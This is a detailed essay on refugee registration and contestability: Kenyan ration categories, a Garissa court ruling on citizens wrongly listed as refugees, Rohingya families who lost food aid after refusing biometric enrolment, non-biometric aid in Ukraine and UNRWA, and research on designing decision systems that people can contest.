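Additional funding helped most refugees more than appeals could have. In 2026, WFP raised rations to 80% of the food basket for Category 1 and 60% for Category 2. It dates the increase to February in one document and to April in another, and planned to maintain it until September. Category 3 stayed at 20% and Category 4 at 0%.

UNHCR's *Nutritional Status of Refugees and Host children in Kenya (2025)* (2026) found that 4% of young children in Kalobeyei had severe acute malnutrition in 2025, three times the share in 2021. In May 2026 the governor of Garissa, the county that includes Dadaab, asked UNHCR to review the system, according to Dawan Africa's *Dadaab Governor Nathif Jama urges UNHCR to restore refugee food support* (2026). The number of refugees has grown while humanitarian budgets have shrunk. Kenya had 555,183 refugees in May 2022 and has since passed 835,000,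 according to Kibii's *World Bank raises alarm over aid cuts to refugees* (2026).

The new rations also meant that families just below the boundary between Categories 2 and 3 had twice as much to gain from an appeal as when the protests began. In August 2025, a family of five that moved up from Category 3 to Category 2 gained about $20 of food a month. At the 2026 rations, the same move was worth about $40, because the Category 2 ration had tripled while Category 3 received only 20% of a full ration. The agencies had still not published how many appeals had succeeded.

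## A court challenge to wrong refugee records in Kenya

Refugees who disputed their food category in 2025 could appeal only to the agencies that had set it. Kenyan citizens on the country's refugee register, however, could go to court. Most were ethnic Somalis from the north-east, and the state refused them identity cards because it had recorded their fingerprints as those of refugees. In January 2025 the High Court in Garissa ruled that the state had violated the constitution by keeping people on the register after its own officials had confirmed that they were Kenyan.

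### How citizens became refugees on paper

The Dadaab camps opened in Garissa county in 1991 for people fleeing the war in Somalia. The camps had food, clinics and schools that nearby villages often lacked, and repeated droughts killed the herds that Kenyan Somali families lived on. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 people whose parents, relatives or family friends had registered them in a camp between 1992 and 2016. Two were under three years old at the time. Four stayed only a few hours or days, to get food. One man's parents took him when he was eight, after their 50 cows had died.

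More than 50 others spoke to the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa (2026) for *Project Profile*, a series in the Kenyan publication The Elephant. Many of the children were on the register because relatives or neighbours had added them to a household to get a larger ration, sometimes without the parents' consent. Other families had not lied. Gitahi (2024) explains in *Navigating the legal landscape of double registration in Kenya* that Kenyan women who married refugees often lived in the camps, and UNHCR registered their children as refugees, although having one Kenyan parent makes a child a citizen.

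Adults who registered themselves usually claimed to be Somali. Farrah Budhul Uleh arrived in May 2009 with a household of eleven and told the clerk that they had fled fighting in southern Somalia. He had never been to Somalia, and he hid the Kenyan identity card he had held since 1988. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that year that it was comparing newcomers' fingerprints with Kenya's national register, but it has since told The Elephant that it did not do this. Such a check might have identified Uleh as Kenyan, but it could not have identified his children, because the register holds only adults' fingerprints.

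UNHCR knew about the problem by 2008. In a report that year, quoted by The Elephant, the agency said it had helped identify more than 10,000 Kenyans in Dadaab and expected their deregistration to be complete within months. A 2016 verification exercise found 40,454 cases, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID in Africa this week*, and most later accounts round this to 40,000.

### The check at eighteen

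Kenyans must apply for an identity card within 90 days of turning eighteen, and failing to do so is an offence. The registrar takes each applicant's fingerprints, and the authorities check them against refugee records. If they find a match, they refuse the card.

The matching software is usually right in these cases, because the same person is in both registers. The mistake is in the rule officials apply to the match, which treats a refugee record as proof that someone is foreign. More accurate fingerprint matching would only have led officials to wrongly treat more citizens as foreign.

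How the government came to hold the records is less clear. The Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Biometric purgatory* (2021), a report by the Garissa organisation Haki na Sheria, dates the sharing to 2012. UNHCR dates it to a 2016 agreement that gave the government's refugee department access to its registration database so that the state could take over registering refugees. Privacy International's *When ID leaves you without identity* adds that UNHCR had also helped the government build its own refugee database, which worked with the national fingerprint system.

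In 2014, UNHCR had refused a law enforcement request for the same data during Operation Usalama Watch, a security sweep in which police rounded up Somalis in Nairobi. UNHCR says the 2016 agreement barred the use of personal data for anything unrelated to protecting refugees. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it allowed officials to use the data to reject citizens' applications. People familiar with the process told The Elephant that officials may search UNHCR's records when somebody applies for a card, but neither the government nor UNHCR has confirmed this.

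Without an identity card, a Kenyan cannot open a bank account, register a SIM card, vote or take a formal job. One man finished his course at a Nairobi college but could not graduate, because he needed a card to rent the gown. The people Human Rights Watch interviewed could not enter government offices or courts, where visitors have to show identification. In May 2021, police stopped two of them on their way to Nairobi to tell members of parliament about the problem, and detained them until lawyers got the pair's local chiefs to vouch for them.

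Some people lost both state and humanitarian help. According to The Elephant, an old, blind man in Wajir county got nothing from the state's cash programmes because he had no card. But Uleh was still receiving WFP food vouchers in May 2025, sixteen years after he registered. A family like his would lose that food aid when it left the refugee register and regained its nationality.

### What the vetting committees asked for

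The government responded by vetting people. It held a first exercise in 2015 or 2016, a large one in Garissa in November and December 2019, and further rounds in 2023 and 2024. Registration officials, the refugee department and the intelligence service took part. Applicants had to bring documents and "sponsors" whose fingerprints officials could check. According to the people who later sued, committees also demanded grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates, which many poor herding families had never had. The Standard's *Government commence process to de-register Kenyans from UNHCR* reports that a circular for the 2023 round asked for proof of age and the applicant's refugee number. Someone whose uncle registered them at age two to get a few days of food may never have seen that number.

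People had no simple way to find out whether they were on the refugee register. To check, people told officials that they had lost their identity cards, because applying for a replacement triggered a fingerprint check. During the 2019 exercise, officials assured Adan Abdi Gase that he was not in the database, but he discovered a year later that he was. He got his card in August 2025. Ali Noor failed vetting in 2019 because his fingers were recorded in the national database as "deformed". He tried again in 2023 and received a card in 2025.

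The state has good reason to be careful, since a refugee who obtains a citizen's card can vote and travel freely. It also has to guard against brokers, whom a local official warned about in 2023. These concerns explain why vetting takes time, but not why people who had passed it remained on the register.

By October 2020, some 14,000 people had passed, according to KBC's *14,000 Kenyans delisted from UNHCR database* (2020), but the interior ministry said they faced further processes before getting cards. The judgment in the later court case gives a figure of 14,762 people cleared in Garissa. For Wajir it gives 4,952 in the list of what the petitioners asked for and 4,592 in the summary of their written arguments. One of these is probably a typing error, since they differ only in the order of the middle digits. The total was therefore 19,714 or 19,354. The court did not settle which is right,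 and did not need to, because its orders apply to everyone cleared and don't specify a number.

A committee could only recommend that a person be recorded as Kenyan again. Someone else then had to remove the refugee record, and the National Registration Bureau had to issue the identity card, with final approval in Nairobi. According to *Biometric purgatory*, the registration law had no provision for such cases, and Human Rights Watch found no procedure for people to ask UNHCR to delete their profiles. The offices that received a clearance letter therefore had no legal instructions for handling it.

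In January 2022, the government handed out ID cards at a school playground in Garissa. Reuben Kimotho, the director of national registration, apologised for the delay and blamed it on legal hurdles and the need to involve experts, The Star reports in *14,000 delisted from refugee database get ID cards* (2022). A lawsuit over the delay had by then been running for five months. The commissioner for refugee affairs swore the state's reply on 19 January, apparently the day of the ceremony. Privacy International credits pressure from campaigners for the cards. A general election was also due that year, and a senior interior official urged the recipients to get their voter's cards immediately.

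A few months later, The Star's *Garissa residents to resume vetting process for ID cards* (2022) reported that about 12,000 people had received cards. Several thousand others had been cleared on paper but still had no card, and more than 20,000 had not been cleared. Namati (2025), a legal empowerment organisation, listed the programme as progress in a submission to the UN's review of Kenya's human rights record.

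### An organisation sues for thousands of people

According to the journalist Mwendwa, Haki na Sheria had lobbied for ten years on behalf of people wrongly recorded as refugees when it went to court on 12 August 2021. Three individuals joined it as petitioners. Hamdi Muhumed's mother had taken him to Dadaab as a child. An uncle had registered Sahal Abdi Amin there in 2003, when he was eight. Deka Muktar Gure, a divorced mother, had registered herself out of desperation, apparently before she turned eighteen. The petitioners sued the Attorney General, the interior minister, the director of national registration, the refugee commissioner and UNHCR. Kenya Law published the full decision as *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025).

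In an ordinary lawsuit, each of the nearly 20,000 cleared people would have had to bring their own claim, and many could not have got past the guard at the courthouse door. Article 22 of Kenya's 2010 constitution lets people petition over fundamental rights on behalf of others who are not parties to the case. Justice John Onyiego readily accepted that the three petitioners, who had good paperwork, could speak for everyone affected, and that article 23 allowed him to grant remedies covering them all.

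Each petitioner produced a birth certificate or school records and a parent's identity card. Amin and Gure also had letters from August 2020 and June 2021 in which vetting committees had cleared them, and the state did not dispute these letters.

### The unclean hands defence

The state relied instead on the old legal principle of "unclean hands", under which a court may refuse to help people whose own wrongdoing created their problem. It argued that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune by lying to get aid, which was a crime.

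Onyiego agreed that they had lied, and disapproved somewhat of people who had "sold" their birthright for refugee benefits. But he called the lie "inevitable", since the government had left these families without food, water or health care, and said that the agencies should have checked who was a refugee. Citizenship by birth is a right that can be taken away only on grounds set out in law, and a false refugee claim is not one of them. This protects both adults who lied and children on whose behalf others lied. A ruling that excused only the children would not have helped Uleh.

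The Refugees Act of 2021 makes it an offence for a Kenyan to knowingly register as a refugee, punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 shillings, three years in prison, or both. As of April 2024, Gitahi knew of nobody charged under it, and UNHCR says it persuaded the government not to prosecute. But people must state their refugee number to be vetted, which amounts to a written admission, so adults who registered after the law took effect have a reason to avoid vetting.

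### Why the data-sharing claim failed

The petitioners also argued that UNHCR had broken its duty to do no harm. They said it had taken sensitive data from vulnerable people without their informed consent and passed it to the government without telling these people or assessing the risks. They argued that the government had then used the data to deny them their nationality.

UNHCR did not take part in the case because it is immune from national courts, so nobody from the agency explained what it had shared, with whom, or on what terms. The petitioners' evidence was also thin. The judge struck out an affidavit they had submitted as expert opinion from Laura Lazaro Cabrera, a legal officer at Privacy International, because they had not asked the court's permission to introduce it.

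That left the argument with little support, and Onyiego dismissed it in a paragraph. He wrote that UNHCR and the refugee department were "like twin brothers or sisters", and that the same was true of the registration bureau. They shared information for policy and planning, he said, and the petitioners had not shown precisely which constitutional right this had breached.

The part of this reasoning about the registration bureau is weak. A refugee department needs refugee records to do its work, but the bureau issues identity cards to citizens, and it used the records to turn applicants down. Evidence since collected in The Elephant would have helped the petitioners argue this. UN auditors found that by April 2020 UNHCR had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for the registration database it introduced in 2015. UNHCR says the 2016 agreement limited what the government could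 do with the data. It also says that it tells refugees, in a language they understand, what it collects and who may see it, but Uleh remembers only being asked where he was from.

Losing this argument did not deprive the petitioners of their cards, and they had not asked for compensation. The loss will affect people who have yet to apply, because the check at eighteen remains in place. A baby whom a Kenyan family registered in 2016 will face it in 2034.

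### The orders

The judge divided the victims into those the committees had cleared and those still waiting for vetting. For the first group, he found that the state had breached article 47 of the constitution, which entitles everyone to administrative action that is lawful, fair and prompt. Officials had never explained the delay. He issued orders of mandamus, which compel officials to carry out a legal duty.

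| Order | Who has to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Take Amin and Gure off the refugee database | The Attorney General and interior minister, who must make the refugee commissioner and UNHCR do it | Immediately |
| Issue identity documents to Amin and Gure | The Attorney General, interior minister and registration bureau | 60 days (22 March 2025) |
| Take everyone already cleared off the database | All those sued | 60 days |
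| Set up or revive the vetting committees | The interior minister and refugee commissioner | 60 days |
| Start vetting the others | The same | Six months (21 July 2025) |
| Report on progress to the court | Those sued | After the six months |

The judgment is slightly inconsistent, because the judge's reasoning gives 90 days to remove Amin and Gure from the database. The more serious flaw is that the orders entitle everyone already cleared to removal from the refugee register within 60 days, but set a deadline for identity cards only for Amin and Gure. The judge wrote that the others should get cards too, but an official who deletes their records and does nothing more has arguably obeyed the order.

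Muhumed won less than the other two. He had a birth certificate, his mother's identity card and his father's death certificate, but he had not produced a clearance letter. The Standard reports that the state had vetted him and found him to be Kenyan. The court declared that officials had acted unconstitutionally by giving him neither a card nor a reason, but it did not declare him a citizen.

The court also could not compel UNHCR to carry out its orders. In November 2024, John Burugu, then the refugee commissioner, had told a committee that Kenya only processes the data in the refugee database on behalf of a third party. If so, the state can say that the register isn't its own, and the owner has immunity. Onyiego therefore ordered ministers to make UNHCR act. This depends on UNHCR's goodwill, but the agency seems willing, since it says it has helped remove at least 12,000 Kenyans from the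 database.

### Why the court would not declare the others citizens

Onyiego refused to declare the unvetted people citizens because he had no power to do so without proper vetting. He followed *Gedi*, a 2014 case in which a court had turned down a similar request. The refusal is defensible, because a blanket declaration would have meant deciding the citizenship of about 20,000 people without evidence about each of them, and some might turn out to be refugees.

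The refusal also sent them back to the committees that had stalled. The petitioners had asked for a fair mechanism and complained about the demand for grandparents' papers. The judge ordered the committees to hurry but did not say what proof they could require, so a committee could meet every deadline and still reject people for lacking documents their families never had. The Standard reported that the court had ordered the deregistration of at least 40,000 people within 60 days, about twice the number the order covered.

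Each side paid its own costs. Haki na Sheria (2025) called the judgment life-changing and said that living without a card had made the country an "open prison". Its programme manager told Astariko (2025), in *State given 60 days to deregister Kenyans from refugee database*, that the organisation expected the government to meet the timeline.

### What has happened since

The government did not meet the court's deadlines. In January 2026, Haki na Sheria told The Elephant that, as far as it knew, no vetting had taken place within the 60 days. Limited exercises began around Dadaab and Masalani in October 2025, almost three months after the six-month deadline, and were still going on in January. The organisation knew of none in Wajir, Turkana, Nairobi or Isiolo, where many of those affected live. The government had relied on a public announcement instead of contacting people individually, and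 people living in the bush to avoid police checkpoints could easily miss it. Haki na Sheria had no figures for how many people had come off the register. Accounts from 2026 do not mention the progress report that the state owed the court.

Some people did get their cards in 2025, including Uleh, Gase and Noor. But a committee had interviewed Uleh, one of 4,132 people on its Garissa list, in June 2024, seven months before the judgment. The ruling may have sped up the printing of these cards, but it did not prompt the vetting.

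Mercy Mwasaru, the refugee commissioner, told Okata in an April 2026 interview for *Stateless at Home* that the state had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and was working on the remaining 26,000. She said the process was slow because it involved several agencies, and security and intelligence staff had to guard against fraud. The interior ministry gave the same figure of 14,000 in October 2020, before the IDs of 2022, the vetting of 2024 and the court case, so it is probably out of date. If the petitioners' higher figure is right and the 2024 committee cleared everybody on its Garissa list, fewer than 17,000 people would still need vetting. The large gap between the commissioner's number and the petitioners' suggests that nobody is keeping a public tally of the cases, which a court would need to check whether officials had obeyed it.

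The people still waiting for identity cards in April 2026 had been waiting for years. Amina Saida was two when her parents moved to Dadaab in 2006. When she applied for a card in 2022, she showed her parents' Kenyan cards, but the registrar told her she was from Somalia. Adan Gure passed vetting in 2020, and officials promised him a card within three months. He told Okata that they had removed his name from the refugee database but never issued the card, an outcome that the gap in the court's orders allows. Interviews that Privacy International published from 2019 include a man called Adan with a similar story of a wife who had gone abroad as a refugee. He may be the same person.

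President William Ruto announced an end to the extra vetting that Kenyan Somalis faced when applying for any identity card, although Kujenga Amani's *President Ruto's Decision to Scrap National ID Vetting for Kenyan Somalis* (2025) notes that he also said vetting would continue in a standard form. In September 2025, Haki na Sheria and five other groups complained that the extra vetting had not ended, according to Hajir's *Civil societies urge government to enforce an end to ID vetting* (2025). The announcement concerned ethnic profiling of applicants, so a person whose fingerprints are wrongly in the refugee database would still need to have them removed.

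### What a refugee in the same camp would lack

Suppose a Somali refugee in Dadaab has the family from the earlier examples, with one child missing from the record. The refugee lives a few tents away from a Kenyan who registered during the same drought. The error in the refugee's record is easier to correct than the one in the Kenyan's, but much harder to challenge in court.

The difference is smaller in Kenyan law than it seems. Article 47 protects every person, and refugees have won cases in Kenyan courts with an organisation's help. When the government threatened in 2021 to close the camps, the legal aid group Kituo cha Sheria and others filed a petition against the closure, which a court allowed in March 2024. Refugees also have rights on paper similar to those in the double registration case, since the Refugees Act entitles them to identity documents (UNHCR, 2026). UNHCR's *Annual Results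 Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) records continuing delays in issuing and renewing these documents, so a refugee who has waited years for a card could plausibly sue the state using Onyiego's reasoning on delay.

A refugee cannot make UNHCR, which holds the household record, or WFP, which sets the ration, answer in a Kenyan court for a decision about food. The government's refugee department helps run the appeals against food categories, so a lawyer might ask a judge to order it to give reasons, though nobody seems to have tried this. Even a successful case would bind only the department, which has no food to distribute.

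Kenyan petitioners could also rely on citizenship by birth, which no official had granted them. Onyiego answered the unclean hands defence by saying that people do not lose this citizenship by lying. A refugee's status, however, depends on a decision by the state, and 218,255 people in Kenya were still waiting for that decision at the end of 2025. An applicant who admits to a false entry in their record may put their whole claim at risk, so they have far more to lose than a Kenyan petitioner by going to court over a ration.

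Muhumed also had proof, a mother's identity card and a Kenyan birth certificate, both issued by the same state. People who fled a war often have neither document, and the best record of their identity may be the one they want to dispute.

Haki na Sheria kept up the challenge through a decade of lobbying and a court case that took almost three and a half years. Its executive director, Yussuf Bashir, was also the petitioners' lawyer. The people it represented had political weight too, whereas refugees cannot vote. Garissa, Wajir and Mandera counties have more than 600,000 registered voters between them, and a senator and four members of parliament attended the ceremony when the cards came out in 2022.

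The Shirika Plan may reduce one of these obstacles. The plan, an 11-year programme according to *Kenya's refugee policies win international praise, but fall short at home* (Crane, 2026), would move basic services from aid agencies to government systems. If a county office one day decides who gets help in Dadaab, a refugee it wrongly leaves out will be able to sue that office.

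## Group refusal of biometric registration

Refugees who cannot sue an aid agency can still refuse to cooperate with it. Complaint channels and appeals exist to correct mistakes, so they offer little to people whose records are accurate but who object to the registration itself. These people may not want to give fingerprints, may distrust the authorities who will see them, or may reject the wording of the new card. In Bangladesh, several hundred Rohingya families with such objections refused biometric enrolment and lost their food aid in early 2025.

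UNHCR's right to object covers only grounds particular to one person. It could help a woman who can show that a certain official is looking for her, but it does much less when everyone in a camp fears that their fingerprints will reach Myanmar, because that fear is not particular to any of them. Refusing together at least forces the agency to respond to the shared objection.

### The 2023 registration update

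The registered camps at Nayapara and Kutupalong had 41,584 residents in June 2023, according to UNHCR (2023). Many belong to families who fled Myanmar long before the mass flight of 2017, in the early 1990s, and who hold UNHCR papers from that time.

In UNHCR's *Registration Update Exercise Notice*, the agency and the Bangladeshi government announced that they would update the records of all these earlier refugees from 2 May 2023. Everyone aged five and over had to give fingerprints and iris scans. The authorities would mark anyone who declined as "inactivated", and that person "will not benefit from any assistance in future", according to the wording quoted in *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025). Some refugees interviewed for this article, an opinion piece by a critic in The Diplomat, said officials had first told them enrolment was voluntary.

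By the end of the exercise in January 2024, UNHCR had updated the details of 35,340 people, or 86% of its target (UNHCR, 2024). Of the remaining 5,750 or so, some had presumably died or moved away, and others may have enrolled later.

The refusers' food stopped more than a year after the exercise ended. Afzol Mia (not his real name), who has lived in Nayapara since 1991, said his family had received no rice, cooking gas or soap since March 2025. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* describes a letter of 17 March in which Yoko Akasaka, UNHCR's head of operations in Cox's Bazar, confirmed that people without biometric registration could not receive humanitarian assistance.

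UNHCR says that clinics, shelter, schooling and civil registration remain open to everyone, but Mohammed Iqbal, a refugee in Kutupalong, said that clinics had turned people away when they showed their old papers. Both accounts could be true, since a clinic worker who had heard only the blanket rule in the March letter might well refuse a patient whom UNHCR meant to include.

### Four hundred people or four hundred families

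The Diplomat's news report puts the number at 300 to 400 families, and its opinion piece at some 400 families with at least 2,000 members. These figures are consistent, since households in the two camps averaged 5.2 people. But *Biometric Aid Cutoff 400 Rohingya Refugees Left Without Food in Verification Dispute*, from the Rohingya news site Rohingya Khobor, gives about 400 individuals.

The smaller figure may come from an error that another outlet corrected. Biometric Update's article is titled *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*, but its web address still refers to 400 refugees. Rohingya Khobor's report shares several details with that article and may have followed an earlier version.

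The unit is therefore more likely to be families, but this is unsettled because UNHCR does not appear to have published its own count. The totals also depend on how one counts a family that lost only part of its ration. Shofika Khatun, a mother in Kutupalong, said that two of her four daughters had come off the ration list for not giving biometrics.

### Old papers and a missing word

The families wanted to keep the cards and data sheets UNHCR had issued in 1991 and 1992. Officials told them that the new registration would replace these documents, and the families feared losing proof of a status they already had. The same camps had a similar dispute years earlier. In Kaladan Press's *Refugees from Burma refusing rations in Bangladeshi refugee camps*, a Nayapara resident explains that refugees refused their rations when the authorities replaced their original ration books with cards.

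The new identity cards also omit the word "Rohingya", which appeared on the early ration books. Myanmar does not count the Rohingya among its recognised ethnic groups, so a document with the name on it may help in a future claim to citizenship. The omission mattered more than the scan to some of those who refused. A community elder in Nayapara told Rohingya Khobor, "We are not refusing biometric registration. We are asking for recognition."

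Help desk staff could not grant that request. Bangladesh insists that official documents call these people "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar Nationals", and the cards carry the government's crest as well as UNHCR's. UNHCR could change the wording only if the government agreed.

### Names sent to Myanmar

The distrust dates mainly from 2018, when UNHCR and Bangladesh began registering the refugees who had arrived since 2016. The Oman Observer reported that Bangladesh's refugee commissioner, Abul Kalam, told reporters the authorities would share the data with Myanmar, which would help repatriation. That November, after refugees protested, a UNHCR official told Reuters the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that Reuters had left out the context.

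The protesters wanted the word Rohingya on the cards and asked aid agencies to keep their biometrics from Myanmar. Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps* reports that their leaders called a three-day strike. In a statement quoted by Asia Times, they warned that Myanmar could use the data to label them as members of an armed group or as "Bengali foreigners". Global Voices' *For Rohingya refugees, ID systems have brought coercion, violence and denial* (2020) describes video interviews in which women who had refused registration said that camp authorities had beaten them.

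Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) later found that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with photographs, thumbprint images and other details, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Of the 24 refugees the organisation interviewed, 23 said UNHCR staff had told them they needed to register to get aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Staff asked the other man for permission, but he felt he could not refuse and still get his card.

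One refugee noticed only on the walk home that somebody had ticked "yes" to data sharing on his receipt. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 refugees could read. Twenty-one learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would send them back. By the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees in the camps to return.

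UNHCR denied breaking its rules. It said that staff had asked each refugee separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and that most had agreed. The agency added in Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* that families who declined kept the same services. It said the checks protected the refugees' right to return, since most had no papers proving they came from Myanmar. It said it had found no resulting harm, but conceded that some people might have needed a fuller explanation. It had carried out several smaller risk assessments, but not a full data protection impact assessment.

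Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many of the hundreds of thousands of refugees gave real consent, especially since 21 of those interviewed were on the lists. UNHCR could settle much of the argument by publishing how many refugees answered "no". If almost none did, just after the refugees had gone on strike over this issue, it would be hard to believe that staff had asked the question clearly.

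Later events have shown that some of the protesters' fears were justified. By 31 July 2026 Myanmar had confirmed 308,797 of 828,824 submitted names as former residents, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (2026). Myanmar had also accused 4,241 people of involvement in terrorism and said it could not verify another 113,507. The number of submitted names has barely changed since 2021, which suggests that Bangladesh has sent few new ones. The people who enrolled at Nayapara and Kutupalong in 2023 may therefore not be on the list.

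UNHCR told Biometric Update that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. This is consistent with its 2021 statement that Bangladesh had drawn up the lists, partly from non-digital copies of data UNHCR had collected. But the refugees were worried that data collected by UNHCR would reach Myanmar through Bangladesh.

### UNHCR's defence and the replies to it

UNHCR gives its usual reasons for biometrics and adds that donors need reassurance while the Rohingya response is short of money. It says it counselled the refusers individually and in groups, reviewed their objections, and found no specific risk that would justify treating them differently. It also says it identified no protection risks from stopping their food.

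That last finding is hard to accept. The refugees are not allowed to take formal jobs or leave the camps without a pass, so a family without rations has to rely on neighbours or illegal work. UNHCR also reviewed objections to its own exercise, and the independent committee that should hear appeals against such reviews does not seem to be meeting.

Privacy International objects to making aid conditional on registration. It told The Diplomat that a person's decision not to register "should never lead to a denial of access to services", and that consent means little when people who refuse could lose life-saving help. The Diplomat also cites a 2001 conclusion by UNHCR's governing committee, which treats registration as a means of protecting refugees and nowhere authorises cutting their aid if they refuse.

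To get their food back, the families also held a sit-in outside the government office at Nayapara on 3 March 2025 and sent registered letters to two Bangladeshi officials and UNHCR's country representative on 27 April. They then complained to four UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who can question an agency but cannot give it orders. Their demands included food for every registered family, a written explanation of who receives the data, and an outside audit that Rohingya representatives would help to lead. These protests were smaller and quieter than those in Kakuma, and there is no sign that they restored anyone's rations.

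### The position in 2026

There seems to be no public record of whether the standoff has ended. According to UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Continuous Registration Exercise*, refugees from the 1990s can still update their records, so some of the families have probably enrolled to receive food again.

The rules are now more explicit. In its current privacy notice for Bangladesh, UNHCR tells refugees that they may object, but that doing so may in some circumstances lead to deregistration and the end of protection and assistance. Losing registration is worse than losing food because, according to the same notice, registration can protect people from arrest and forced return. UNHCR also cites its mandate, not the refugee's consent, as the legal basis for using the data.

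A new government database will give more Bangladeshi authorities access to refugees' details. According to UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, seven government bodies will be able to consult it, including the home ministry, the passport department and the Election Commission. UNHCR says that the change adds no new categories of data, that it will let refugees buy SIM cards legally, and that Bangladesh has given an assurance that it will not pass the data on to Myanmar.

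The refugees who refused registration had predicted that the government would gain wider access to their data. Digi Bangla Tech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database* (2025) reports that on 19 March 2025, two days after UNHCR's letter to these refugees, an Election Commission official announced that UNHCR had agreed to share Rohingya data. An elder in Cox's Bazar called this a "clear betrayal" in Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement Fear Persecution*. The Commission wanted the data to keep refugees off the voter rolls, but the plan stalled over who would control it. The Bangladeshi news site Risingbd (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission was preparing to ask UNHCR for a way to query the records instead.

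Other offices may already have such a link. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that the government has connected the Rohingya database to its national identity server. As a result, a passport office turned away Mizanur, a Bangladeshi whose fingerprints were in the refugee records. Kenya's doubly registered citizens have the same problem.

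### Aid without compulsory biometrics in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, aid organisations sent Ukrainians more than $1 billion in cash, many of them without requiring biometrics. According to The New Humanitarian's *You Don’t Need to Demand Sensitive Biometric Data to Give Aid*, which draws on interviews with six aid workers, some agencies had at first assumed they would use biometrics to stop people claiming twice. Ukraine's government refused to let them collect its residents' biometric data, and a group of international charities told the UN agencies that they would not collect it either.

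Agencies registered people by tax number or passport instead, and used a shared system to look for duplicates among encrypted records. Such a check needs no similarity threshold, because two numbers are either identical or different. It can miss a person who gives a tax number to one agency and a passport to another, and it excludes people who have neither.

The article shows that agencies can deliver cash on this scale without biometrics, but it gives no figures on fraud or duplicate payments. Ukraine had advantages that Bangladesh's camps lack. Most Ukrainians have a tax number, their government enforces a data protection law, and the charities depended less than usual on UN money. The state and some well-funded organisations could refuse biometrics on behalf of Ukrainians who disliked them.

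### UNRWA's change of method

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, dropped only iris scans, though it is often described as having dropped biometrics altogether. Dorothée Klaus, its director of relief and social services, described the decision in Biometric Update's *‘You cannot trust a vendor’*. UNRWA's list of refugees was out of date because people had no incentive to report deaths or departures. The agency first sent out many staff to update the list, but donors questioned the cost and withdrew their funding. When the crisis in Lebanon forced the agency to expand cash aid quickly, it prepared an iris-scanning system in four months.

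Refugees and activists objected that the scans might leak to third parties, or that UNRWA might use them to announce a lower number of refugees. After months of deadlock, UNRWA agreed with some of its donors to abandon the scans. Refugees now verify their identity online, where software compares a live photograph with their identity document. They also answer further questions and receive a code that proves their identity for cash payments.

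This is still biometric verification, but it relies on a document the person already holds. Klaus expected it to be less cost-efficient than iris scanning and somewhat easier to cheat, though "already pretty close". UNRWA has not published measured results to support this official's estimate. An online check is also harder for people without a phone or a connection.

The refusal succeeded largely because UNRWA could not run the scheme without broad support. In Bangladesh, 400 families would be about 5% of the two camps' residents, so UNHCR could finish its exercise without them.

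### Whether refusal is a free choice

UNHCR disputes the claim that it makes families choose between hunger and biometrics. It can point out that it counselled the families, that registration is still open, and that nobody physically forces them to enrol. But a choice is free only if a person can refuse without serious harm, and losing food is serious harm in a camp where people are not allowed to work.

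UNHCR's better argument is that it does not need consent. States require photographs for passports without pretending that applicants are free to decline, and UNHCR's current notice takes much the same position. This is more honest than asking for consent that people cannot withhold, but UNHCR must still show that the requirement is necessary and the penalty proportionate. The penalty is especially hard to defend for young children, who lose the same food when their parents refuse even though they made no decision themselves.

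UNHCR's strongest practical argument is that it cannot serve people it cannot identify. This has some force for new arrivals without papers. It is much weaker for families who have held UNHCR documents since 1991, because the agency knew them well enough to invite them to meetings and counsel them individually. Without their biometrics, however, UNHCR cannot rule out that someone also has a second registration under another name.

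Feeding 2,000 refusers would cost between $14,000 and $24,000 a month at the current rates of $7 to $12 per person given in *Bangladesh*, published by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Even if every one of them drew a second ration, the fraud would cost only the same amount again. In its public statements on the dispute, UNHCR has not reported how many duplicates the update found in the two camps, so nobody outside the agency can compare this cost with what enrolment saved.

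The agency could reasonably worry about the precedent. If anyone could keep receiving food without enrolling, people with two registrations would have a strong reason to refuse, and the duplicate check would miss them. But UNHCR could limit an exemption to people with papers from the 1990s and their children, a group that new arrivals could not join. Staff could use an old card, a photograph and a visit to confirm that each person exists and still lives in the camp. These checks would also take people who have died or left the camp off the list, which was part of what the 2023 update achieved.

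## Designing decision systems that people can contest

UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government fixed the terms of enrolment before the Rohingya families could object, so the families could only accept or refuse. Contestability researchers, mostly computer scientists, designers and lawyers, study how to build ways to dispute decisions into a system from the start. Few have studied refugee camps, and many assume that users can read and have a lawyer to help them and a regulator to complain to.

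### What the researchers propose and assume

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) sets out contestability by design. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in automated decisions, and Almada argues that designers should prepare for it while they build the system, together with a representative sample of the people it will affect. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's bare minimum, that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a particular decision. Access for third parties matters in a camp because many people there cannot complain for themselves.

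Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its draft principles for AI. The submissions describe a process in which a person learns of a decision, gets an explanation, finds a clear route to a review and receives a new decision. Most of the writers wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions, and few considered whether these would suit automated ones. The submissions came mainly from universities and companies, so they included little input from the people most exposed to such decisions.

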